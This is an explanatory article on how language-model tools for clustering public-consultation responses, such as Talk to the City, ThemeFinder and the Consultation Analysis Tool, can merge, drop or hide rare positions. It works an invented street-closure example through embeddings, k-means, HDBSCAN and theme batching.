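# How language-model clustering of public opinions loses minority and rare positions

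## What opinion-clustering tools do and what it means to lose a position

Opinion-clustering tools are programs that sort large numbers of opinions into groups, count the groups and describe them in a short report. Governments, trade unions and online communities use them when they ask many people an open question and get more text than their staff can read. In recent years, developers have given more of this work to large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The report is far shorter than the comments it summarizes, and the positions most likely to be lost are those that few people hold.

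Organisers accept that risk because reading the responses takes so much time and money. In a public consultation, a public body publishes a proposal, asks questions about it and lets anyone answer. The British government runs about 500 consultations a year, and analysing the answers takes some 75,000 days of staff time and costs £20 million, according to *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, a press notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That averages 150 days and £40,000 per consultation, and large ones take much more. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) mentions consultations with hundreds of thousands of responses and estimates that turning free text into themes by hand typically takes over half of the whole budget. For online debates, Goldberg,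 Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024) estimate in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* that analysing one dialogue thoroughly takes dozens of hours and some comfort with statistics.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) write in *Position* that citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, partly because they need trained facilitators and a venue. They argue that thousands can take part if software can sort and condense what people contribute, but that the condensing has to preserve minority perspectives. They concede that summaries written by LLMs often underrepresent those perspectives.

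### From comments to a summary

In an invented example, a city council proposes to close a shopping street to cars and receives 5,000 comments. Of these, 500 concern disabled access. Most of the 500 object that disabled people could no longer reach the street by car, but 25 object that home carers, who drive from client to client, could no longer reach the people they look after. Those 25 are 5% of the comments on disabled access and 0.5% of all comments.

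A comment is everything one participant submitted in answer to the question, and a claim is a single point or argument within it. Suppose one of the 25 comments reads, "I wash and dress two clients on this street every morning and I bring the hoist in my car. The pavement is a disgrace too." That comment contains two claims. Some tools begin by splitting every comment into its claims.

The tool then creates categories in one of two ways. The first is to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. An algorithm groups nearby comments into clusters, and a model or a person names them. The second is theme generation, in which an LLM reads the comments and directly lists themes, which are named categories such as "disabled access" or "trade for local shops". In theme mapping, the tool goes back through the comments and labels each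 one with the themes it mentions, often more than one. The tool then counts the comments for each theme, and a model or an official writes the summary, usually with the largest themes first.

An error in one step affects later steps but not earlier ones. If theme generation produces no theme for home carers, even perfectly accurate mapping cannot restore their point, because mapping assigns responses only to themes on the list.

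### Three families of tools

Polis collects very short texts and lets people vote on them. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren founded it, and a non-profit, the Computational Democracy Project, now maintains it. In the demonstration that Goldberg and colleagues reproduce, on a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, participants see a statement by someone else, press agree, disagree or pass, and may add a statement of up to 140 characters. They cannot reply to one another. The software groups participants by how they voted, not their texts by content, and displays the statements that each opinion group shares. LLMs then describe the groups in prose. The best-known use was in Taiwan, where the vTaiwan project used Polis in the mid-2010s to look for common ground on ride-sharing between taxi drivers and regular users of taxis and Uber (Turan and McKenzie, 2024, *How Can AI Be Used to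 Inform Policymaking?*). Some later conversations have been far bigger, with tens of thousands of participants, thousands of statements and millions of votes. Remesh, a related platform, differs mainly in that a moderator sets the topics.

Talk to the City takes free text of any length, including interview transcripts. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), the institute began designing the tool in February 2023 for the leaders of any constituency, from a trade union to a government agency. On an early project page, *Talk to the City*, the institute described a program that extracts arguments, groups similar ones into clusters and subclusters, and lets readers explore the result as a map of opinions. By June 2024, Turan and McKenzie were describing a different order, in which an LLM first reads all the text and writes a two-level list of topics and subtopics. It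 then extracts the key claims from each response, files each claim under a subtopic, merges claims with the same content and pools their supporting quotations. Finally, the software sorts the topics by number of claims and produces an interactive report. This order matters to the home carers because the model writes the list of topics before it extracts any claims, and sorting by volume pushes small topics towards the bottom of the page.

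Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs used Talk to the City in late 2023 to analyse transcripts from workshops about the future of AI. Turan and McKenzie report that the tool found topics the formal programme had not covered. Other users include the Mina Foundation, an organisation with token-based voting, and Silent Cry, an activist group that serves formerly incarcerated people in Michigan. The Recursive Public project combined two of the families of tools. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes how participants submitted statements and voted in Polis, and the organisers then used an LLM and Talk to the City to group and map the arguments.

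The AI Objectives Institute also used the Michigan interviews for an early accuracy check. The tool extracted 529 claims, and reviewers flagged 4.91% of them as inaccurate or miscategorised, or removed them. That rate is low, but the check covered only claims the tool had extracted, so it could not reveal points that interviewees made and the tool missed.

The British government has built two tools specifically for consultations. Consult comes from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team within DSIT, and belongs to a suite of civil-service software named Humphrey, as Dunton reported in *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test* (2025). It is built on an open-source library, *ThemeFinder*, which uses an LLM to assess the sentiment of each response, propose themes for batches of responses, combine similar themes and rewrite the rest in a standard form. The library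 can also reduce the list to a target number of themes before mapping responses to them. In Consult, officials approve the list before the mapping starts, and they can add, edit or remove themes.

Consult had its first live test in 2025, on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Scottish officials also reviewed each of the 2,000 responses by hand, according to PublicTechnology's *AI tool for collating consultation responses shows well in first major test* (2025). i.AI then tried the tool on a call for evidence about the water industry and on a large consultation about disability benefits, described in the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In September 2026 the team was still testing it on a few live consultations and planned a wider release for 2027, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. ThemeFinder's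 developers still advise against using the library for anything critical.

The other British tool is the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which the Department for Transport developed with the Alan Turing Institute. CAT makes several independent LLM passes over the comments, each in a different random order, then merges the resulting themes. It also produces a list of rare themes, called "golden insights". Officials check both lists against a random sample of comments, and then several LLMs vote on which themes each comment mentions. The Department for Transport has used CAT on about 200,000 responses, most of them to a consultation on the rules for booking driving tests. The other pilots covered a national transport strategy, net-zero ports and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine.

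### Minority positions, rare positions and groups of people

A position is a stance together with the reason for it. In the street-closure case, the 25 who write about home carers and the other 475 who write about disabled access share a stance, opposition to the closure, but hold different positions. An exemption for cars with a disabled passenger would satisfy most of the 475 but do nothing for a carer who drives alone.

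The 475 hold a minority position, which has fewer holders than the dominant one but enough to form a visible group. The 25 hold a rare position, which appears in under about 5% of comments. Minority and rare positions together make up the long tail. The 5% line is a convention used in practice. The Department for Transport borrows it from the research firm Savanta as the minimum for a main theme, and warns that its calculations are sensitive to the choice. Incubator for AI leaves out themes below the same line when it tests whether Consult ranks themes in the same order as human reviewers. Its reason is that small errors would move infrequent themes up and down the ranking too easily. That is sensible for a test of rankings, but it means the test's good result applies only to common themes.

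A small percentage can also represent many people. The average question in the driving-test consultation drew 25,600 responses, so a position held by more than 1,200 people could still fall below 5%. Rare themes can also outnumber main ones. Across CAT's pilots, officials ended up with 480 main themes and 749 rare ones, even though the rare list includes only points that seemed relevant to policy.

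Minority and rare positions are different from the positions of demographic groups. Some disabled residents will want the street closed because traffic frightens them, and most of the carers are not disabled. Most people who feel they are in the minority do not hold unusual opinions either. Writers on these tools sometimes conflate the two ideas. Goldberg and colleagues warn that LLMs struggle to represent the opinions of minority groups, by which they mean kinds of people, but the home carers' problem is that few comments make their point, whoever wrote them.

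Fairness tests that compare groups of respondents give little evidence about whether a tool preserves positions. Incubator for AI compared Consult's mapping for respondents with and without a disability or health condition and found no difference. The Department for Transport ran a similar test on three questions and found that age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and language explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Both results are encouraging about how the tools treat groups, but a tool can treat disabled and non-disabled respondents equally well and still lose the home carers' point from both. In the department's test, human researchers had also written the list of themes beforehand, so a position missing from that list could not lower anyone's score.

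### Four ways to lose a position

The home carers' point can go missing in four ways:

- It is merged when the tool folds the 25 comments into "disabled access", so that they add to the total of 500 and nobody can see what they argued.
- It is dropped when the tool never extracts the claim, or when no theme on the list covers it and the 25 comments count towards nothing.
- It is mislabelled when the tool files the 25 comments under "residents' parking", or reads them as support for the closure.
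- It is left out of the summary when "home carers" has its own theme and a correct count of 25, but the report describes only the ten largest themes.

Some of these losses are easier to detect than others. Merging is the hardest to notice because nothing in the report is false; 500 people did write about disabled access. A dropped point may leave comments without a theme, which someone can find by checking the remainder. A reader can detect a mislabelled point by opening the comments behind a theme and seeing that they do not fit, which is a good reason for reports to link each theme to its sources, as Talk to the City's do. A point left out of the summary is still in the data, and an official can recover it by reading the full table.

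Merging is also the only one of the four that people often do on purpose. Officials who reviewed CAT's themes for the Department for Transport had trouble deciding whether accessible travel should be one general theme or several, one for each mode of transport. This is nearly the same as the home carers' case, and the right answer depends on what the report is for. The reviewers merged some themes because they overlapped, and split others. Human analysts can also merge more than the software does. In some of the older consultations on which the department tested CAT, analysts had used themes as broad as "Benefits (general)", where the tool listed the particular benefits.

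### How much the loss matters

The case for worrying about lost positions starts from the fact that respondents to a consultation, unlike those in a poll, choose themselves, so the share of comments that mention a theme does not measure the share of the public that holds a view. The Department for Transport accepts this and concludes that a more common theme is not necessarily more influential. In its internal guidance, it prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. If the council in the example had overlooked home care, it could learn this from one comment, and the other 24 would add little. The 475 comments on access by car might repeat something the council already knew.

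Lazar and Manuali make the same point in terms of what democracy is for. They argue that a summary wastes what the public knows if it misses the one or two brilliant ideas in a consultation. If it leaves out a few people whom the policy would seriously harm, it treats them as less than equal and gives them a ready reason to reject the outcome. They fear that LLMs are prone to both failures, because the models tend to reproduce what is frequent and uninformative in a body of text and are worse at picking out what is rare and informative. The evidence they cite dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes partly from research on other tasks, so it is a reason to test current tools but doesn't establish how well they perform.

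Any summary of the 5,000 comments has to leave something out. Incubator for AI calls theme generation a "condensation exercise" that is necessary to make sense of the responses. Manual analysis can miss positions too. Human analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. In the street-closure case, a random sample of 100 comments would have a 60% chance of containing none of the 25 about home carers, and a sample of 200 would have a 36% chance. For very large consultations, some government teams analyse only a portion of the responses, whereas CAT and Consult process each one.

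There is also some evidence that careful analysts miss themes even in comments they have read. When the Department for Transport compared CAT's themes with lists that researchers had made independently, about half of CAT's themes had no match on the researchers' lists. The researchers may have overlooked some of these themes or judged them unimportant, and the model may have invented others, but the comparison could not show which.

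Lazar and Manuali accept that human summarisers are biased but still want to hold software to a higher standard. An official can be held accountable for a mistake. The biases of many officials will also partly cancel out, while one model applied to hundreds of consultations repeats the same bias in all of them. The second reason is stronger for rare positions. If a model habitually treats care work as part of disability, it will lose the carers' point in every consultation where they raise it, with no second analyst with other habits to notice the error.

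The comparison with human work also depends on whether themes can be added once the list is complete. In the conventional method, analysts write the list from a sample but then read all the comments to map them, and an analyst who first comes across the home carers at comment 3,000 can propose a new theme. In the disability-benefits trial, Consult could only choose among the listed themes. The human reviewers checking its work could also tick "none of the above" for a substantive point outside the list, and did so for 4.5% of responses. Incubator for AI fairly concluded that the list had missed no common theme. But the reviewers in that phase checked 70,738 responses, so 4.5% is more than 3,000 answers with a point the list did not cover. The percentage does not show whether those were 3,000 unrelated remarks or a hundred rare positions held by 30 people each.

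## Splitting comments into claims and clustering them by similarity

In some embedding-based tools, an LLM first splits each comment into claims, and the tool then embeds and clusters the claims instead of the whole comments. The early version of Talk to the City and several prototypes at the Department for Transport worked this way. Nobody lists themes beforehand, so the 25 home carers get their own theme only if the LLM extracts their point and the clustering algorithm can group their claims separately from similar ones.

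### What claim extraction discards

A comment that covers several subjects is hard to assign to one cluster. The care worker with the hoist also complained about the pavement, and a single embedding of her whole comment would fall somewhere between the two subjects. Splitting the comment first should help, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) split and rewrote contributions to the Grand Débat National, France's nationwide consultation in 2019. The resulting texts formed better clusters than the originals.

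Five annotators with a background in political science marked up 1,231 of these contributions. They found 2,285 "argumentative units", each on one topic, which correspond roughly to claims. Each contribution contained between one and eleven units. Within each unit, the annotators labelled solutions (proposals for action), statements (feelings or observations) and premises (justifications, evidence or examples). They left out any other text.

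Premises matter most for rare positions, which may differ from common ones only in their reasons. The annotators found 762 premises, so at least two-thirds of the units gave no reason. A tool that kept every solution but discarded every premise would lose about a fifth of the labelled passages. It would also lose the reasons that distinguish the 25 carers from the other 475 people who object on grounds of disabled access.

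Personal experience is easy to lose this way. A human reader infers from the hoist that the care worker opposed the closure and that carers need cars, though she wrote neither. A model instructed to extract arguments may find none in her sentence, or it may supply a more familiar one, such as "disabled people need car access", which merges her comment with others before clustering starts.

Conditions can disappear when a model shortens a comment to its main clause. "I could live with the closure if carers had permits" can become support for the closure or a demand for permits, neither of which is quite what the person wrote. Even accurate extraction loses information when a comment takes a mixed stance. Suppose a father writes that the closure would make the street safer for his son but would keep the son's carer away. The model extracts one claim for the closure and one against it, and the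 two go to different clusters. The report shows one point on each side, and the council never learns that the same person made both or that he was describing a trade-off.

Measuring how often such things happen is hard because people disagree about what counts as a correct extraction. When two French annotators marked the same contribution, their units matched fairly well if half the text had to overlap (an F1 of 0.72) but much less well if the units had to be identical (0.42). They agreed only moderately on whether a passage was a solution, a statement or a premise, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These trained annotators were most consistent in identifying solutions and less consistent with other parts, including the reasons on which a rare position depends.

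Some comments are lost before extraction. Lequeu and colleagues removed duplicates and any contribution shorter than 30 or longer than 600 characters, which cut 355,000 contributions to 240,000. That is reasonable for a research dataset but would be a bad default for a government. It would drop "Think of the home carers!", which has 25 characters, as well as long contributions, which are likely to contain conditions and personal histories.

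The French team also had LLMs rewrite each unit in a uniform style, so that it made sense on its own, and annotators corrected the results. This can make a rare claim usable. For example, "They would never get to me in time" makes sense alone only if the rewrite adds "home carers" from the sentence before. The team also wanted a uniform style for fairness, because how clearly people write is related to their socioeconomic status, and clumsy wording could otherwise affect how later steps process a comment. However, the rewriting deliberately removes detail. "I bring the hoist in my car" is distinctive, but if it is rewritten as "home carers require vehicle access", it will probably look much like the 475 claims about car access for disabled people.

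Talk to the City also merges duplicate claims, and the AI Objectives Institute lets report creators set how aggressively it does so. This is needed because up to 10% of the opinions in early reports either repeated another opinion in the same topic or were filed under the wrong topic. After the Michigan interviews, the institute wanted, among other improvements, fewer duplicates and more prominence for surprising claims. These two aims conflict when a surprising claim uses almost the same words as a common one. A cautious setting merges only near-identical claims, which leaves some repetition. Report creators can also ask for longer quotations, which would show readers the condition or the hoist but lengthen the report.

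### Why opposed claims lie close together

Software usually compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when both lists of numbers point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. Embedding models learn to give high similarity to texts with related meanings, and two texts on the same subject share most of their vocabulary even when they take opposite sides. For example, "Home carers cannot manage here without a car" and "Home carers can manage here without a car" make opposite claims but differ by three letters.

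Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, measured the effect with arguments from Kialo, a debating website where users attach supporting and opposing arguments to a thesis. They embedded pairs of arguments that agreed and pairs that disagreed, using the popular model all-mpnet-base-v2, and compared the two sets of similarity scores. The divergence between the two distributions was 0.004, where 0 would mean they were identical. The similarity score was therefore almost useless for telling whether two arguments were on the same side. NV-Embed-v1, a much larger model that led a standard ranking of embedding models, had the same weakness.

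The problem persists in newer models, even when the user states which side they want. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three models a claim and an instruction to find arguments for it or against it. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. Adding a slower model that processes the claim and the argument together reduced this only to 38.5%. A clustering pipeline typically gives the embedding model no instruction about sides, so the model has less information for separating them.

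Suppose ten neighbours in the street-closure consultation reply that home carers manage well on foot. The algorithm would probably place their claims close to those of the 25 carers. Even if it formed a small cluster called "home carers and cars", the cluster's count of 35 would combine 25 objections with ten rebuttals, and a hurried reader could take it for 35 objections.

Developers can train a model to take account of stance. In one of their methods, Ghafouri and colleagues applied a penalty to each pair of arguments. If the two agree, the penalty is the distance D between their embeddings. If they oppose each other, it is max(m − D, 0), where m is a chosen margin. Training reduces the total penalty by pulling agreeing arguments together and pushing opposing ones at least m apart. The version they preferred, which trained only small modules added to the model, raised the divergence from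 0.004 to 0.44, while its correlation with human ratings of general similarity fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Retraining the whole model raised the divergence to 0.71 but reduced the correlation to 0.63.

They then searched tweets by members of the US Congress for statements close to "Abortion is murder", using party as a stand-in for stance. The share of results from Republicans rose from 67% to 80%, but at the same similarity threshold the total number of results fell from 141 to 15, and the number from Republicans fell from 95 to 12. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missing tweets. For someone looking for rare positions, though, the higher share isn't worth losing most of the relevant texts.

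Sparacino and colleagues found a different drawback to training. It cut Qwen3-Embedding-8B's share of wrong-side results from 39.7% to 2% on held-out arguments from its training collection. But on another set of arguments, the share of results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, and for an older model, Instructor-XL, from 7.5% to 22.6%. They call this "topical collapse" and attribute it to the models learning to attend to words such as "supports" and "refutes" at the expense of the subject. A more varied set of training examples, including arguments that an LLM had rewritten to reverse their stance, reduced the problem in sufficiently powerful models.

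The more serious drawback for rare positions may be one that neither study tested. The penalty above treats any distance between two agreeing arguments as an error, and the 25 carers are on the same side as the other 475 people. A model that fully minimized this penalty would move the carers' arguments closer to those of the other 475, even though the clustering needs to separate them.

Stance alone is not enough to separate distinct positions. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) uses comments from a real consultation on whether Ireland should abolish the Seanad, the upper house of its parliament. Experts had sorted the comments into three groups, which wanted to abolish the Seanad, reform it, or keep it only until the lower house, the Dáil, had undergone suitable reform. The second and third groups both oppose abolition, so a tool that sorted the comments perfectly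 by stance would merge them. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that their model may need more training to handle subtle differences in stance, and further adjustment for texts that contain several arguments.

### How k-means treats a small group

Even perfect embeddings leave the question of where to draw the boundaries. In k-means, the simplest of the common algorithms, someone has to choose the number of clusters, k. The algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each claim to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its claims, and repeats until nothing changes. Its objective is to make the within-cluster sum of squares as small as possible:

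W = Σ ‖x − μ(x)‖²

Here x is the embedding of a claim, μ(x) is the centre of the cluster that contains it, and the sum runs over all claims.

Suppose one cluster contains two groups, with n₁ and n₂ claims, whose centres are a distance d apart. While they share a cluster, the common centre lies n₂d/(n₁ + n₂) from the centre of the first group and n₁d/(n₁ + n₂) from the centre of the second. Giving each group its own centre removes n₁ times the square of the first distance and n₂ times the square of the second. The reduction in W simplifies to:

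n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) · d²

If each comment contributes one claim, separating the 25 carers from the other 475 reduces W by 25 × 475/500 × d², or 23.75d². Using the extra cluster to divide a theme of 1,000 claims about local shops into two halves whose centres are d′ apart would reduce W by 250d′². Separating the carers therefore reduces W more only if d is more than about 3.2 times d′. So large a distance is unlikely, because both groups write about the same street, the same cars and the same disabled residents.

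A larger consultation doesn't help. With ten times as many comments in the same proportions, there would be 250 carers, but both reductions would also grow tenfold, so the carers would still have to be 3.2 times as far away.

Adding more clusters eventually separates the carers. If all the distances were equal, halving any cluster of more than 95 claims would reduce W by more than separating the carers would. With 5,000 claims, there would be more than 50 clusters before the carers got their own. The real number is probably lower, because the halves of a cluster tend to lie closer together after each division, but it could easily exceed the ten or twenty themes that fit in a readable report.

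The starting centres matter too, because k-means can settle on an arrangement that isn't the best overall. In the Department for Transport's prototype, an LLM chose both the number of clusters and the initial centres. A centre that started among the carers' claims might keep them together even where a different arrangement would have a smaller W, but the LLM would only place one there if it had identified home care as a topic.

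The naming step can then hide the carers' claims completely. In the department's prototypes, an LLM identified each cluster's theme from the responses nearest its centre. The carers' claims would probably lie towards the edge of a disabled-access cluster, so the LLM might name and describe the cluster without ever processing them.

### HDBSCAN, noise points and two-dimensional maps

HDBSCAN looks for regions where claims are tightly packed, separated by sparse ones, instead of measuring distance to a centre. As it raises the required density, large regions split into smaller ones. It keeps the regions that persist over a wide range of densities and contain at least a minimum number of claims, and it labels any claim outside them as noise. Hirokazu Nishio is a researcher at Cybozu Labs in Japan whose profile page lists several projects in "broad listening" (using AI to consult large numbers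 of people). He notes that HDBSCAN copes well with noisy data, makes few assumptions about the shape of clusters and, unlike k-means, doesn't require anyone to fix the number of clusters in advance.

The minimum cluster size determines whether a rare position can form its own cluster. If the minimum is 1% of 5,000 claims, a cluster needs at least 50, so the 25 carers cannot form one, however similar their claims are to each other or however far they lie from everything else. The algorithm adds their claims to the cluster of other disabled-access claims if they are close to it, and otherwise labels them as noise. A distinctive rare position can therefore be represented worse than one that resembles other positions, because claims labelled as noise don't count towards any cluster.

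The Department for Transport's HDBSCAN prototype set the minimum cluster size as a percentage of the dataset, though the department does not give the figure. Splitting comments into claims makes a percentage minimum harder for rare positions to meet. At the French rate of nearly two claims per comment, 5,000 comments produce about 9,300 claims, so a 1% minimum rises from 50 comments to 93 claims, while the number of claims about home carers may still be 25. A fixed minimum, unlike a percentage, can be met in a large consultation by a position that many people hold, even if they are a tiny share of respondents.

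Developers have to decide what to do with noise points. Leaving them out of the report drops the carers' position. Collecting them under "other" preserves the total but mixes the carers' claims with jokes, complaints about the questionnaire and every other rare position. Assigning each noise point to its nearest cluster gives every claim a theme and makes the report look complete, but the carers' claims end up in "disabled access" after all. This option is the worst for anyone checking the result, because it leaves no unassigned claims to inspect.

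Many tools also flatten the embeddings before clustering them, partly so that people can look at a two-dimensional map. UMAP, a common method, finds each claim's nearest neighbours and then arranges all the claims so that neighbours stay together. No flat map can preserve every distance between thousands of points with thousands of coordinates, and UMAP distorts mainly the long distances. If the carers' claims are nearest to one another, they may appear as a small separate group, which makes them easier to distinguish from other claims. If their nearest neighbours include general claims about disabled access, UMAP draws the two groups together, and a clustering algorithm that uses only the map cannot separate them again.

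Principal component analysis, which the department used in its HDBSCAN and hierarchical prototypes, can also hide small groups. It keeps the directions along which the claims vary most and discards the rest. A group's contribution to the total variation follows the same formula as the gain in k-means, so the direction that separates 25 claims from 475 contributes little, and the method may discard it before clustering begins.

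BERTopic, a popular package for finding topics in text, usually combines UMAP with HDBSCAN. Niitsuma, Nakawake and colleagues, in *文埋め込みに対するグラフベースクラスタリング*, a Japanese paper on clustering sentence embeddings, object that such methods treat topics as separate "islands". Opinions often vary gradually. In the street-closure example, some disabled residents might drive, while others depend on lifts from relatives or on visiting carers, with no clear gap between their claims. The researchers propose linking claims that share neighbours into a network and adjusting the distance scale for each region. On data where meanings may be continuous, this gave better clusters than density-based methods and a fast variant of k-means. The tests measured overall cluster quality, so they don't show whether small positions benefited.

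### Which algorithm Talk to the City uses

The name Talk to the City covers tools that group claims in different ways. The institute's early project page, *Talk to the City*, does not name the algorithm behind its map of opinions. In an undated note, Nishio identifies the method as BERTopic with UMAP and HDBSCAN, but gives no minimum cluster size and doesn't explain what happened to noise points.

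His identification leaves some doubt about the final step. BERTopic lets developers replace HDBSCAN with another algorithm, so the use of BERTopic does not prove that HDBSCAN produced the published clusters. Nishio's later notes suggest that it may not have. In *Should UMAP results be clustered*, written in November 2024 after experiments with clustering a UMAP map, Nishio (2024) objected to forcing every point into one of k clusters, which HDBSCAN does not do unless a developer adds a step for the noise points. Under HDBSCAN, the carers could turn up as noise, while a method that assigns every point would hide them in a larger theme. Anyone auditing an early report would have to look at the code that produced it.

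By version 0.2, which the AI Objectives Institute documented in May 2024, the tool clustered opinions by prompting an LLM. Report creators edit the prompts GPT-4 follows to extract, cluster, merge and summarise opinions. They can change the number of clusters at each of two levels and suggest themes for the upper one. This version belongs with the tools that write theme lists directly, and the arithmetic of k-means and HDBSCAN does not apply to it.

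According to Nishio, people in Japan used the software in May 2024 to analyse public comments on AI and copyright collected by the Agency for Cultural Affairs, and later for the Tokyo governor's election and a television programme. Nishio (2024), in *pTTTC2024-11-12*, records an experiment with the code from a television news project on the 2024 general election. He ran HDBSCAN on 7,574 embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, without first reducing them to fewer dimensions. He hoped for 30 to 100 clusters and considered a minimum cluster size of 5. This was a personal trial, and the broadcaster's own report may have used a different method.

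The full run on all 7,574 claims took five minutes, compared with about five seconds for a random sample of 1,000. But a position with 25 claims in the full set would have only about three in the sample, too few to form a cluster even with a minimum cluster size of 5.

In March 2025, a team around Takahiro Anno released a more formal successor, Kouchou-AI. Nishio had worked on broad listening for Anno's 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. In *public information AI*, Nishio (2025) explains that Kouchou-AI reuses part of Talk to the City and adds a hierarchy that readers can drill down into and a function that picks out dense clusters of opinion. The announcement doesn't name the clustering algorithm or give its default settings, but it mentions detailed settings that users can adjust, so two Kouchou-AI reports may treat a group of 25 differently.

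### The Department for Transport's comparison of four methods

While developing CAT, the Department for Transport tested four ways of combining LLMs with older clustering methods. In each, an LLM first broke the responses into their separate points. Three of the prototypes then clustered embeddings. The fourth used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which ignores embeddings and finds topics from words and short phrases that tend to occur together. The department compared the resulting themes with a reference list:

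| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| HDBSCAN | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| LDA | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

On these figures, k-means missed about a fifth of the themes and hierarchical clustering more than two-fifths. Hierarchical clustering starts with single claims and repeatedly merges the closest groups, so the result depends on where it stops. The department tried 30 stopping points and chose one using the silhouette score, which is higher when claims are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Because the score is averaged over all claims, it barely changes when 25 of them lose their cluster. That may explain why this method found fewer themes but was usually right about the ones it found, although the department did not investigate the cause.

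The department's annex does not name the consultations behind these figures or break recall down by theme size, so it is unclear whether the missed themes were the rare ones. It also does not show that the figures are comparable with those for the finished tool, which found 75% of human themes in the blind test with a precision of 0.50. The k-means prototype scored higher on both measures, but the department reports that its LLM-only method outperformed the blended ones and had more consistent recall. The two sets of figures therefore probably come from different data or different rules for matching themes.

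The comparison does show that, with the same kind of preparation, the choice of clustering method and settings changed recall by 23 percentage points. A consultation report that says only that "AI grouped the responses" therefore omits important information about the method and settings.

### Making small clusters visible

The most direct remedy is to lower the minimum cluster size. With 5,000 claims, a minimum of 50 allows at most 100 clusters, while a minimum of 5 allows up to 1,000. The actual number would be well below the limit, but many of the additional clusters would group claims only because they happened to be worded alike. Nishio got more clusters as he reduced the minimum, and he had doubts about the value of those with only two claims. The report would include the carers, but among many trivial clusters.

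The online tutorial *Clustering* recommends putting many specific clusters inside larger ones, because a handful of broad clusters is too general to be useful, and a thousand clusters are just as unhelpful if readers can't see how they relate. Kouchou-AI's hierarchy also offers this arrangement. The report could show "disabled access" with 500 claims at the top level and "home carers" with 25 beneath it. This keeps the front page short, but readers who never open the lower level will miss the carers.

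A hierarchy helps far more if the tool clusters each large theme again on its own. Among the 500 disabled-access claims, the alternative to separating the carers is to halve the whole 500, which reduces W by 125d′². The carers then need to be only about 2.3 times as far away, instead of 3.2. The effect on HDBSCAN is even greater, because a minimum size of 1% is now 5 claims, which a group of 25 easily exceeds. Neither improvement occurs if the tool only displays finer divisions from a single run over all 5,000 claims with the same minimum size.

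Nishio suggested that a tool could describe only a few dense clusters and leave the remaining points visible on the map without a label. He argued that forcing every point into a cluster makes the task needlessly difficult and probably worsens the AI's descriptions. Kouchou-AI's function for dense clusters follows a similar idea. However, selecting by density has its own bias. Twenty-five people who copied the same template letter would form a very dense cluster, while 25 carers who each described a different working day might not.

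Displaying the unlabelled points gives someone a chance to find the carers. But if a third of the 5,000 claims remained unclustered, they would have to search more than 1,600 claims in no particular order. Running the algorithm again on only these claims, with a smaller minimum, would shorten the search. It would still miss the carers if the first run had put them in "disabled access", so an official worried about merged positions has to search the large clusters as well as the unclustered claims.

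## Theme lists written directly by a language model

In ThemeFinder, CAT and the later versions of Talk to the City, an LLM reads the comments, proposes themes and merges the proposals into a shorter list, without relying on distances between embeddings. The 25 home carers' comments no longer need to form a cluster, but they can still end up without a theme. Each prompt may contain too few of them for the model to propose one, or the model may propose one and later merge it into "disabled access".

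### How ThemeFinder builds its list

According to ThemeFinder's *API reference*, the theme generation stage sends comments to the LLM in batches of 50 by default and asks it to identify the common themes in each batch. The 5,000 comments on the street closure would make 100 batches, each with its own list of themes. No prompt at this stage includes all the comments or the lists from other batches.

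The next stage, condensation, uses only these lists, not the comments. The LLM receives up to 75 proposed themes at a time and combines similar or overlapping ones. If more than 30 themes remain, the software shuffles them and runs another round. It stops when the list has 30 themes or fewer, or when two rounds in a row fail to shorten it, and then runs one final round even if the list is already short. In practice, this loop makes 30 a ceiling for almost every consultation, whether it has 500 comments or 50,000, although the documentation says the process leaves the number of themes to the model and has "no artificial target".

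In the refinement stage, the LLM rewrites the remaining themes as clear descriptions in a standard form, usually all in one prompt. Theme mapping then uses these descriptions and no other output from the earlier stages.

The stages differ a little between versions. The package page for *ThemeFinder* 0.8.2 lists sentiment analysis as the first stage, while the pipeline in the API reference omits it and ends with "detail detection", which flags comments that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. Detail detection doesn't use the theme list, so it might flag the comment about the hoist even if home care has no theme, though it would probably not flag "Think of the home carers!".

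The code also carries a small risk of losing comments without warning the user. Each stage returns a list of the items that the LLM failed to process, but the main function keeps only the list from the mapping stage. If the LLM fails on some comments during theme generation, they contribute nothing to the themes.

### How batches hide a rare position

The average number of comments in a batch that make a particular point is:

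λ = b × p

Here b is the number of comments in a batch and p is the share of all comments that make the point. For the home carers, p is 0.005, so a batch of 100 contains half a comment about them on average. If the comments are in random order, about 20 of the 50 batches contain at least one of the 25, about four contain two or more, and fewer than one contains three or more. The table gives the expected numbers for other batch sizes:

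| Comments per batch | Batches | Average number about home carers | Batches with at least one | Batches with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 22 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 10 | 2.5 | 9 | 4.6 |
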